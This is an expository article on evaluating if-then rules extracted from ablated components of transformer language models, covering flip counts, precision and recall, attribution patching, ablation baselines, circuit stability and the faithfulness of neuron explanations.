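# Evaluating symbolic rules extracted from localized neural network components

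## Components, interventions and rules

Rule extraction means describing what a trained neural network does in if-then statements that a person can read. It is needed because training produces a network's decision logic by adjusting many numerical weights until the network performs well on examples, and those weights mean little to a reader. Researchers have worked on extraction since the late 1980s, mostly with small networks and mostly to describe a network as a whole. In mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, researchers study what the internal parts of trained networks compute. The two fields now overlap. A researcher can find a small part of a language model whose removal changes the model's answers, then fit a rule that predicts on which inputs that part matters.

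Anyone who extracts a symbolic rule from a network component makes a causal claim, that removing the component changes the network's behaviour, and a descriptive claim, that the rule captures when the change happens. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A component may matter on hundreds of inputs that no short rule picks out, and a simple rule may predict when a component is active even though removing it changes nothing.

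### Inside a transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, numbers). *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the subtraction prompt "226 − 68 =" to trace how language models do arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, one of the open models in the study, the prompt has four tokens: the two numbers, the minus sign and the equals sign. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

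The path that these vectors take is the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory, because each layer adds to the vectors and does not overwrite them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer makes two additions, in the order that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives:

h′ = h + attention(h)

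h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions in the text through several attention heads that work in parallel. Sawant and Krejčí split a head's work into setting which positions it reads from and setting what it copies. Nikankin and colleagues found that only a few heads matter on arithmetic prompts, and that each copies information from one operand or from the operator to the final position, where the model produces the answer.

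The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. It computes a large set of intermediate numbers, multiplies each by a fixed vector that training has set, and adds up the results:

m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each intermediate number a is the activation of one neuron, and v is the vector that neuron writes when it is active. The MLP adds the sum m to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In the simplest setting, it outputs the token with the highest score.

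The word "neuron" has a second, confusing use. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, a method that finds influential parts of a language model and attaches rules to them. The paper calls any single activation value a neuron, and in its experiments the value is one coordinate of the sum m. Such a coordinate is better called an MLP output channel. Switching off a neuron in the first sense deletes one term of the sum, across all coordinates, whereas switching off an output channel deletes one coordinate, to which every neuron in that layer may have contributed.

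Neither unit necessarily represents a single concept. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns (superposition), so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Features are also components because researchers can measure and change them individually, but the autoencoder defines them, and a different autoencoder may divide the same activations differently.

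A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Nikankin and colleagues located one for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When they kept the circuit and replaced everything outside it with average activations, the model retained 96% of its score for the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component averaged out. In the MLPs of the middle and late layers, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough. Many of these neurons activate in patterns that a person can name. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operator to such a pattern, and concluded that the models solve arithmetic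 with a "bag of heuristics". If they are right, it is at least reasonable to look for short rules about single components.

### Ablation and flips

A neuron can be highly active on a prompt even if the model doesn't need it there. To test whether the model needs it, a researcher runs the prompt twice. In the first run, the model answers "226 − 68 =" with 158. In the second, the researcher ablates one component, here the neuron, by replacing its activation with a neutral value such as its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the network compute from that value. Suppose the model now answers 148. This change from a correct answer to a wrong one is called a flip.

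Flips are a coarse measure because if the model still answers 158, there is no flip, even if the score for 158 has dropped a lot. According to Nikankin and colleagues, many neurons each raise the right answer's score a little, so a component can contribute to an answer that the model would still give without it.

Sovrano and colleagues define B(x) as 1 if the model succeeds on input x and 0 if it fails, and Bⱼ(x) as the outcome on the same input with component j ablated. The ablation flips x when Bⱼ(x) differs from B(x). They count flips only among eligible inputs, which all have the same outcome before the ablation. For flips from correct to wrong, the eligible inputs are the prompts that the model first answered correctly. Ablation sometimes also corrects a wrong answer, and those flips need to be counted separately, among the prompts that the model first answered wrongly. The same definitions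 apply to behaviours other than arithmetic. In their experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model), B(x) is 1 when the model gives the harmful help and 0 otherwise.

### Predicates and rules

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on an input. MechaRule's vocabulary for arithmetic includes tests such as "first operand divisible by 3" and "result in [175,200]". A Boolean rule combines predicates with AND, OR and NOT and returns yes or no for each input. Most of the rules in this literature have one shape, an OR of several ANDs:

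(p₁ AND p₂) OR (p₃ AND NOT p₄)

Each bracket is a clause, and the rule returns yes if any clause holds. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. It is popular partly because decision trees convert into it directly, as Al Iqbal (2011) shows in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes one clause, and OR joins the paths that end in the same answer. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) also lists rules of the form "at least m of these n conditions" and rules that compare weighted sums of inputs.

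The choice of predicates limits what a rule can express. If the vocabulary has no test for carrying a digit, a component that matters exactly when a sum involves a carry will get a clumsy rule or none. Predicates also need not correspond to anything the network computes. For example, a researcher can work out whether the result is at least 90 for every prompt, even if no part of the model represents that property.

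### Two families of extraction

Decompositional methods read rules from a network's internal units. For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs a, b and c, with weights 3, 3 and −2, and switch on when the weighted sum reaches 5. Of the eight possible input combinations, only a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 switches it on, with a sum of 6, so the unit's rule is "a AND b AND NOT c". The extractor does this for every unit, then substitutes the rules of lower units into those of higher ones until only the network's own inputs remain. Each extra input to a unit doubles the number of combinations, and Al Iqbal identifies this exponential search as the weakness of most decompositional methods. The rule lists can also be hard to follow. *NN2Rules* (2022) derives a complete list that agrees with its network on every input. People find a shortened list easier to follow, but it disagrees with the network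 on some inputs.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. The standard example is TREPAN, in which Craven and Shavlik query a trained network and build a decision tree from its outputs. Because TREPAN needs only those outputs, it works on any network or other classifier. It cannot link a rule to a particular component, because it does not examine the network's internals.

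Using a network's internals to extract rules helps on some tasks but not others. *CGXplain* (2023) directly compares a decompositional and a pedagogical version of one method. On an easy task, both versions produced the same rules because the hidden layers did not improve the rules' match with the network. Using the internals helped on harder tasks, and most on one where the network's own accuracy was only just over 70%.

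Rules about ablated components draw on both families. The researcher chooses a component inside the network and ablates it, but then fits the rule from outside, to a list of inputs marked "flipped" or "not flipped". Al Iqbal's earlier method, HERETIC, was similar but used no ablation. It trained a small decision tree on the recorded inputs and outputs of each unit. Such hybrids are called "eclectic". Because the rule is fitted from outside, it shares the limitation of pedagogical methods. It summarises which visible properties of a prompt correlate with flips, and it can do this well without describing how the component works.

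### What makes an extracted rule good

The usual yardsticks come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, who proposed four qualities. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives working definitions:

| Quality | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test inputs on which the rules give the true answer |
| Fidelity | Share of test inputs on which the rules give the network's answer |
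| Consistency | Whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify test inputs alike |
| Comprehensibility | Number of rules, and number of conditions in each |

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When a network gets an input wrong, rules that reproduce the mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the reverse. Zhou argues that the choice between the two measures depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a readable predictor should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For the second purpose, it is not an advantage for rules to outperform the network, because such rules misdescribe it. Explaining a component falls under this second purpose.

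Consistency can also mean, more loosely, that an extractor produces the same rules each time it runs. *CGXplain* produced the identical rule set each time its developers reran it, while the decompositional method they compared it with gave different rules from run to run. Zhou's definition also covers differences between training sessions.

### Extraction from transformers

For most of its history, research on rule extraction dealt with networks far smaller than a language model. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) applies its method to a transformer and avoids the layer-by-layer substitution that made older methods need so much computation. The method finds neurons in one layer whose activation separates one class of inputs from the rest. It then finds the best cut-off for each neuron, and "this neuron is above its cut-off" becomes a predicate. Every combination of true and false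 predicates that occurs among the inputs of a class becomes a clause, and a decision-tree learner then prunes the result.

The test case was DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Rules built on the first layer classified 38.92% of tweets correctly. Rules built on the last layer used 114 clauses across the four emotions and classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model.

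The rules and the model nearly tie in accuracy, but they could still disagree on almost 39% of the tweets if each were wrong on a different fifth. Geng and colleagues did measure fidelity on four small benchmarks with simpler networks, where it was between 90% and 93%.

Readers can't interpret a predicate such as "neuron 212 is above its cut-off" on its own. To connect predicates to language, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and recorded which maskings made a rule stop applying. For sadness, the first layers depended on words like "the" and "of", and the last layer on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". Masking is a causal test of whether a neuron's activity depends on a word. Because it changes the text and not the neurons, it can't show whether the model's answer depends on the neuron, which ablation tests.

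### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and no real model produced them. They describe a single case, simple enough to check by hand.

A model answers 10,000 addition prompts correctly, and these are the eligible inputs. A researcher ablates one MLP output channel and reruns all the prompts. The model now gets 500 of them wrong, and these are the flips. Prevalence is the share of eligible inputs that flip, here 5%. The researcher then proposes the rule that the channel matters when the first operand ends in 5 and the result is at least 90. The rule returns yes on 600 prompts, so its rule coverage is 6%. Of those prompts, 420 are flips.

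Every prompt now falls into one of four groups, depending on what the rule predicts and what the ablation does:

| Sample prompt | Rule | Answer after ablation | Name of the group | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 + 62 = | yes | wrong | true positive | 420 |
| 45 + 51 = | yes | still correct | false positive | 180 |
| 38 + 57 = | no | wrong | false negative | 80 |
| 12 + 31 = | no | still correct | true negative | 9,320 |

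Only the first two counts come from the rule's "yes" predictions. The 80 false negatives are the flips the rule misses (500 − 420), and the 9,320 true negatives are the rest of the 10,000.

Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are right, or 420 / 600 = 0.70, so the channel matters on seven out of ten prompts where the rule returns yes. Recall is the share of flips that the rule catches, or 420 / 500 = 0.84. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a rule that returned yes on every prompt would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05.

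F1 combines the two in a way that punishes such tricks. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.84 / 1.54 ≈ 0.76

The always-yes rule has an F1 of about 0.10, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.53. Geng and colleagues also use F1 to evaluate the sadness words that NeuroLogic finds. Their list has an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing dictionary of emotion words. This is a clear improvement, but the list is still a weak detector of sad tweets.

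F1 ignores the 9,320 true negatives. Simple agreement includes them, and in the example they dominate the result. The rule matches the ablation result on 97.4% of prompts, but a rule that always returned no would match on 95%. Sovrano and colleagues score their rules with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts.

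## What causal localization shows

Causal localization is the search for components whose ablation changes a chosen behaviour. It starts with every component that might matter and narrows them to a few, each with a flip rate. In the invented example, the 500 flips depend on which component the researcher ablated and what value replaced its activation.

### From a behaviour to a flip rate

The researcher first fixes the behaviour and the eligible inputs, which in the example are the 10,000 addition prompts that the model answers correctly. Ablating every component on every prompt would be the most direct next step, but it usually takes too much computation. According to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still study because it is small, has 32,491 connections between its components. Méloux, Portet and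 Peyrard (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that exact testing takes two runs per connection and input, which comes to about 65 million runs for 1,000 inputs. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects with a method that needs less computation, and ablate only the candidates with the largest estimates.

The estimate relies on gradients. A gradient measures how steeply a score changes when an activation moves slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all components at once. A flip can't serve as the score because a yes-or-no outcome doesn't change gradually. Researchers use a graded score instead, such as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. They also need a second prompt of the same form, say "38 + 62 =" alongside "35 + 62 =", to supply an alternative activation. Edge attribution patching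 (EAP) then estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation a with its value a′ on the second prompt. For a single component, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the estimate as

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × (gradient of the score at a)

The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, so its estimate can be badly wrong when the relationship is nonlinear. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If ablation changes the activation from 2 to 0, the score falls from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. EAP estimates an effect of zero because the gradient at 2 is zero.

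Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. They use five steps. If the activation moves evenly, the points in this example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the lowest two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (0 − 2) = −0.8, which is much closer to −1. In a real network, the method blends the vectors that represent the two prompts, and each activation is whatever the network computes from the blend, so it may not move evenly.

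Hanna and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The correlation between EAP-IG and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. However, EAP-IG did not consistently have smaller errors, and its ranking matched the exact ranking better than EAP's only among the top 50 or so connections. EAP-IG is therefore accurate enough to shortlist connections, but not to report the size of an effect. Researchers who ablate only shortlisted components will also miss any influential ones with low estimates. Exact ablation of a random sample of the rest would give some idea of how many were missed.

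The last step is to ablate each shortlisted component exactly and count the flips, which gives a flip rate such as the 5% in the example. If the researcher tried 1,000 components and kept the one with the most flips, luck probably inflated its flip rate, so the researcher needs to measure it again on held-out data.

### What takes the activation's place

A component's flip rate can change with the replacement value. The 500 flips come from using one value, and another might produce 300 or 900.

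Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it can lie outside the range that later layers normally receive. If a channel's activation is between 4 and 6 on every prompt, setting it to zero may make the model answer wrongly even if the task doesn't depend on whether the activation is 4 or 6. Hanna and colleagues cite earlier advice against zero ablation for this reason.

The mean is usually closer to normal values, but it can also be a value that never occurs. A channel that is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. The result also depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. Averaging over addition prompts preserves what they share, such as the request for a sum, while averaging over web text removes much of that too. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) agreed with a reader who pointed out that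 "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset.

An activation copied from another prompt is a value that the component really takes, but its combination with the surrounding activations may be new to the network. If the channel carries a signal from "35 + 62 =" while the rest of the network processes "38 + 57 =", the network is in a state that no single prompt produces. The result also depends on which prompt the activation comes from. Copying the channel's activation from "45 + 51 =" into "35 + 62 =" may change nothing because both first operands end in 5.

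Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, instead replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model's average performance least, so that any remaining harm comes from losing the component's information. They report that this identifies important components better than earlier replacements do.

Before ablating single components, a researcher can check the replacement activations by applying them to all components at once, which should destroy the behaviour. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) reports this check on a symbolic-regression transformer, a model that reads a table of numbers and writes a formula to fit them. On formulas containing a sine, the intact model always had "sin" among its top three candidates for the next symbol. After mean replacement throughout the part of the model under study, it never did. When the replacement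 activations came from formulas with other operators in place of the sine, "sin" was still in the top three 24% of the time, and this rose to 70% when cosine was the only substitute. Sine and cosine are evidently so alike that swapping their activations removes little of the relevant information, so ablating single components with cosine activations would make many of them look unimportant.

### Backups and joint requirements

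If an ablation causes no flips, the model may not use the component, or another component may do the same job. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a tiny network. Two components, A and B, each send the number 1 to a unit that adds its inputs to get x. If the unit outputs max(0, x − 1), it needs both components to output 1, as in a logical AND. If it outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), either component is enough, as in a logical OR. In a third version, which Chen and colleagues call an ADDER, B sends 1.5 and the unit outputs x itself.

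| Active components | AND output | OR output | ADDER output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation starts from the top row. Removing either A or B alone changes the AND output from 1 to 0 but leaves the OR output at 1. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will therefore find both parts of the AND but neither part of the OR, even though removing both components changes the OR output to 0.

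Restoration starts with both components ablated (the bottom row) and puts one back. Restoring A changes the OR output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND output at 0. Removal tests whether a component is necessary when the rest of the network is intact, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is ablated. A component belongs to an AND if only removing it has an effect, and to an OR if only restoring it does. Parts of an ADDER have an effect in both tests.

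Like the score in the earlier example, the OR output rises to 1 and then stays flat. With both components active, x is 2 and the gradient is zero, so EAP misses both, as Chen and colleagues confirm. EAP-IG blends whole prompts, which can lower A and B together. The same five steps then give each of them an estimated effect of −0.4, although ablating either one alone has no effect. A component with a high EAP-IG score and no flips may therefore still matter, and should be ablated together with others on the shortlist. This quickly requires a lot of compute, because a shortlist of 200 components contains 19,900 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

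Chen and colleagues avoid the search through combinations by using both removal and restoration and comparing the connections they identify with each. They tested this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in circuit research. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model should name Mary. When they removed one or two connections into the same component, the results mostly followed the table. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, and the AND connections typically came from components with different functions, so the OR connections do look like backups.

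The sorting mislabels parts of an ADDER as parts of an AND if removal yields many more connections than restoration, so Chen and colleagues keep the two sets about equal in size. They also concede that their comparison can't identify other logical relations that may exist, such as "one or the other but not both".

Backup components affect extracted rules as well as localization. Suppose in the invented example that a second channel can replace the first on another 300 prompts. Ablating either channel alone flips none of the 300 answers, and ablating both flips them all. The first channel's flip count is still 500, although it contributes to 800 answers. Union coverage also misses the 300, because it counts only inputs that flip when a component is ablated alone. A rule fitted to the 500 flips would describe the prompts where the model depends on the channel and has no substitute, which can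 be quite different from the prompts where the channel contributes to the answer.

### How stable the results are

Researchers often test a whole circuit as Nikankin and colleagues tested theirs for arithmetic, by keeping it and replacing everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues compute the result as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the score of the full model, b′ is the score with everything replaced and m is the score with only the circuit kept. If these are 4, −1 and 3, the result is 4/5, or 0.8. Circuit researchers call this number faithfulness, which is a different use of the word from the faithfulness of a rule.

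A circuit's score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it isn't a true percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports values as far apart as 0.07 and 3.48. A circuit can score above 1 because some components work against the measured answer, and leaving them out raises the score above the full model's.

Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method often changed a circuit's faithfulness score significantly. The published circuits for IOI and for completing Python documentation were much less faithful than reported in more precise tests. Their explanation is that the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do. If the components outside the circuit are given activations from similar prompts, the circuit has to supply only the details that differ between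 prompts, but if they are set to zero, it has to supply everything.

Averages can also hide failures on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which a circuit and its model differed most. They found that the same two circuits failed to match the model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Researchers have since built shared benchmarks with fixed models, datasets and replacement inputs. These make methods easier to compare, but they don't show how much a result would change if those choices changed.

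Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the effect of a connection varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. When they used EAP estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the estimate adds noise to effects that already vary.

They then drew 100 resampled versions of each dataset and searched for a circuit with each. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80. The circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, a smaller model, which is a discouraging sign for work on larger models.

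Changing the method could have larger effects. On a task where an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B had to complete a range of years with a later year, one EAP-IG setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared three connections. But the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so the error rate gave no reason to prefer either one.

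Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. The average result in their own study does not meet that standard. They also point out that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if many of its edges keep changing. They computed exact effects only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks.

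These findings carry over only partly to a single component with an exact flip count. Variation between inputs is not a defect there, because the rule is supposed to explain it. In the invented example, each prompt either flips or doesn't, and the standard deviation of that outcome is about 0.22, more than four times the mean of 0.05. The flip rate is still precise, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points if the 10,000 prompts are a random sample. With only 100 prompts, the researcher would expect five flips and could easily see two or nine. The instability of the search does carry over. A different sample of prompts or a different attribution setting might have put another channel on the shortlist, and the researcher would be fitting a rule to that one instead.

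### Information the model does not need

Looking for important components with a probe takes less compute than intervention. A probe is a small classifier that reads a component's activations and predicts some property of the input. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. Van Breda and Acar located circuits by intervention first, so their symbolic-regression study allows a comparison of the two methods.

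They searched for circuits behind individual operators such as addition, sine and logarithm, and found 28 using various replacement values and scores. A circuit passed if it came within 10 percentage points of the full model's accuracy, if replacing it pushed accuracy below 25%, and if it had no redundant parts. Thirteen passed. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and some of the failures reflect the replacement problem described above, where the behaviour survived even when every component was replaced. The circuits also made up 40% to 78% of the model, so they localize the behaviour only loosely.

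van Breda and Acar then trained probes on ten components inside each circuit and ten outside it, to detect whether a formula contained the operator. Guessing would be right half the time. Outside the circuits, average accuracy was between 88% and 98%, and for most operators it was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy inside. Only logarithm circuits showed a significant gap, in the best case 96% inside and 88% outside.

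Redundancy can't fully explain why probes also succeed on components outside a circuit, even though a circuit without redundant parts would leave out backups. With only the sine circuit found by mean replacement intact, the model had "sin" among its top three candidates every time, compared with never when only the rest was intact. Yet probes averaged 93% on the rest and 94% inside the circuit. The outside components thus contained the information, but the model couldn't produce the sine from them alone. Similarly, a rule that only predicts when a component is active doesn't show whether the model uses that component to produce its output.

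Van Breda and Acar also tested whether individually important components together form a working circuit. They ranked components by how much replacing each one alone changed the score for "sin", then restored them in that order to a model in which all of them had been replaced. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components back before it performed as required. This would be expected if many of the components only work together, as in a logical AND. A list of high-impact components therefore does not by itself explain how the model produces the behaviour.

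### Localization and editing

Finding a component that matters for a behaviour does not necessarily show where to edit the model to change that behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, a restoration method, to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, and then edited the MLP weights of different layers to overwrite it. The tracing results did not help predict which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

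This result makes sense because tracing measures what a layer contributes with its current weights, while an edit depends on what the layer could do with new ones. A layer that plays no special part in recalling a fact may still be able to override it later in the network. The finding doesn't refute the localization, but it means that edits must be tested separately. More recent work still uses localization to guide editing. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses EAP-IG to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour as a step towards editing the model's knowledge.

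### The claim an ablation supports

A flip count supports a causal claim because the two runs differ only in the replaced activation, so any change in the answer comes from that replacement. The claim must specify the experimental conditions, since the flip rate can change with the model, the prompts, the replacement value and the state of the other components. Flips are evidence that the component is necessary on particular inputs, but a separate restoration test is needed to show that it is sufficient.

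Suppose the researcher in the invented example used mean replacement, setting the channel's activation to its average over addition prompts while leaving every other component free to respond. The claim is then that this replacement turns 5% of this model's correct answers into wrong ones on addition prompts like those tested.

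## What a rule can be faithful to

Whether a rule about a component is true depends on what the researcher wants it to predict. "The first operand ends in 5" could describe when a channel is active, when ablating it causes an error, when the channel raises the score of a particular answer, or when the whole model succeeds. A rule that predicts one of these perfectly can be useless for predicting another.

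### Four targets

Let R(x) be 1 if the rule returns yes on input x and 0 if it returns no. The rule is perfectly faithful to a target on a set of inputs if R(x) equals the target on every input in the set. For a component j, there are four targets to choose from:

| Target | Equals 1 when | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | aⱼ(x) > t | The component's activation is above a cut-off t, often 0 |
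| Flip | Bⱼ(x) ≠ B(x) | Ablating the component changes the outcome on an eligible input |
| Output effect | L(x) − Lⱼ(x) > c | Ablating the component lowers the logit L of a chosen token by more than c |
| Model behaviour | B(x) = 1 | The intact model gives the outcome under study |

If the component suppresses the chosen token, ablating it raises that token's logit, and the condition for the output effect becomes L(x) − Lⱼ(x) < −c. The condition for model behaviour doesn't contain j, so a rule can match the whole model perfectly without describing any component.

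A toy network shows how far the targets can diverge. Its inputs are two properties, p and q, each coded as 1 if true and 0 if false. Component C always outputs 1. Component D outputs 1 whenever p is true, but no later component receives its output. The network adds p, q and C's output, and answers yes if the sum is at least 2. Ablating a component sets its output to zero.

| p | q | C | D | Answer | Answer without C | Answer without D |
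|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The intact network computes "p OR q", and without C it computes "p AND q". Ablating C therefore flips the answer when exactly one of the two properties is true. "Exactly one of p and q" is a perfect rule for C's flips, but it misses half the inputs on which C is active. "Always" is a perfect rule for C's activity and also for its output effect, since C adds 1 to the sum every time. The replacement value also matters, because mean replacement would leave C at 1 and cause no flips, even though the network can't compute "p OR q" without C.

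The rule "p" predicts D's activity perfectly but isn't useful for predicting flips, because there are none. D encodes p, in that its output shows whether p is true, but the network doesn't use that information. Van Breda and Acar encountered the same distinction in a real model when their probes could read an operator from components outside the circuit that produced it.

In the invented example, suppose the channel is active on exactly the 1,000 prompts whose first operand ends in 5. The rule also requires the result to be at least 90, so it returns yes on only 600 of them. It therefore predicts activity with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.60, compared with 0.70 and 0.84 for flips. Without the second condition, the rule would predict activity perfectly, but its precision for flips would fall to 0.42 if none of the other 400 prompts flips. In that case, the 80 flips that the rule misses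 would all be on prompts where the channel is inactive. This is possible because mean replacement raises an inactive channel to its average, which adds a signal that wasn't there.

Flips also depend on how close the model's decision was. Suppose that ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 1.5 and leaves all the others alone. If the right answer was ahead of its nearest competitor by 1, the model now gets the prompt wrong, but if it was ahead by 4, nothing flips. In general, a competing answer overtakes the right one when

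(effect on the right answer) − (effect on the competitor) > (original lead)

where each effect is L(x) − Lⱼ(x) for that answer. A component with exactly the same effect on every prompt will flip only the prompts on which the model was nearly undecided. A rule fitted to those flips may mostly describe which prompts the model finds hard. To check for this, a researcher can also fit a rule to the output effect and see whether the two rules agree.

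### Faithfulness and plausibility

People also judge rules by how sensible they sound. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an interpretation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, or how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a model with an added text generator that explains its decisions. A generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing text, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

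Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as something the person explaining has an incentive to pursue, since they may simply want to persuade.

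Symbolic rules can easily sound plausible because researchers pick predicates that people understand. "The sum involves a carry" sounds like a more plausible reason for an arithmetic component to matter than "the second operand is divisible by 7". But if the second rule predicts flips better on held-out data, it is the more faithful one for that target. Plausibility is still useful for deciding what to test first, since a strange rule found by searching thousands of candidates is more likely to be a coincidence.

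"Actual reasoning" is also too broad to measure directly. The four targets are narrower, and a rule can match any of them without revealing how the model computes its answer.

### GPT-4's explanations of neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short explanations, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a random sample of 300 of these correctly describe when the neurons are active. It also tested whether the model uses the neurons, this time with explanations that involve a few common concepts.

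To test activity, Huang and colleagues treated an explanation as the set of all strings it refers to. They then tested the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on a string if and only if the string belongs to that set. An explanation can fail by covering text that doesn't activate the neuron or by leaving out text that does, so they built two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered it. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and excluded the rest.

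Huang and colleagues tested explanations of neurons that were supposedly among the best explained in the model. Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons stayed inactive on over a third of the examples that should have activated them according to the explanations. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the activating text. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons.

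The F1 correlated at −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score, so among these 300 neurons a higher score did not indicate a better explanation. But every neuron in the sample had a score of at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the score could still separate good explanations from bad ones across all 300,000. A poor explanation could score well partly because Bills and colleagues used only ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, and these rarely included a near miss.

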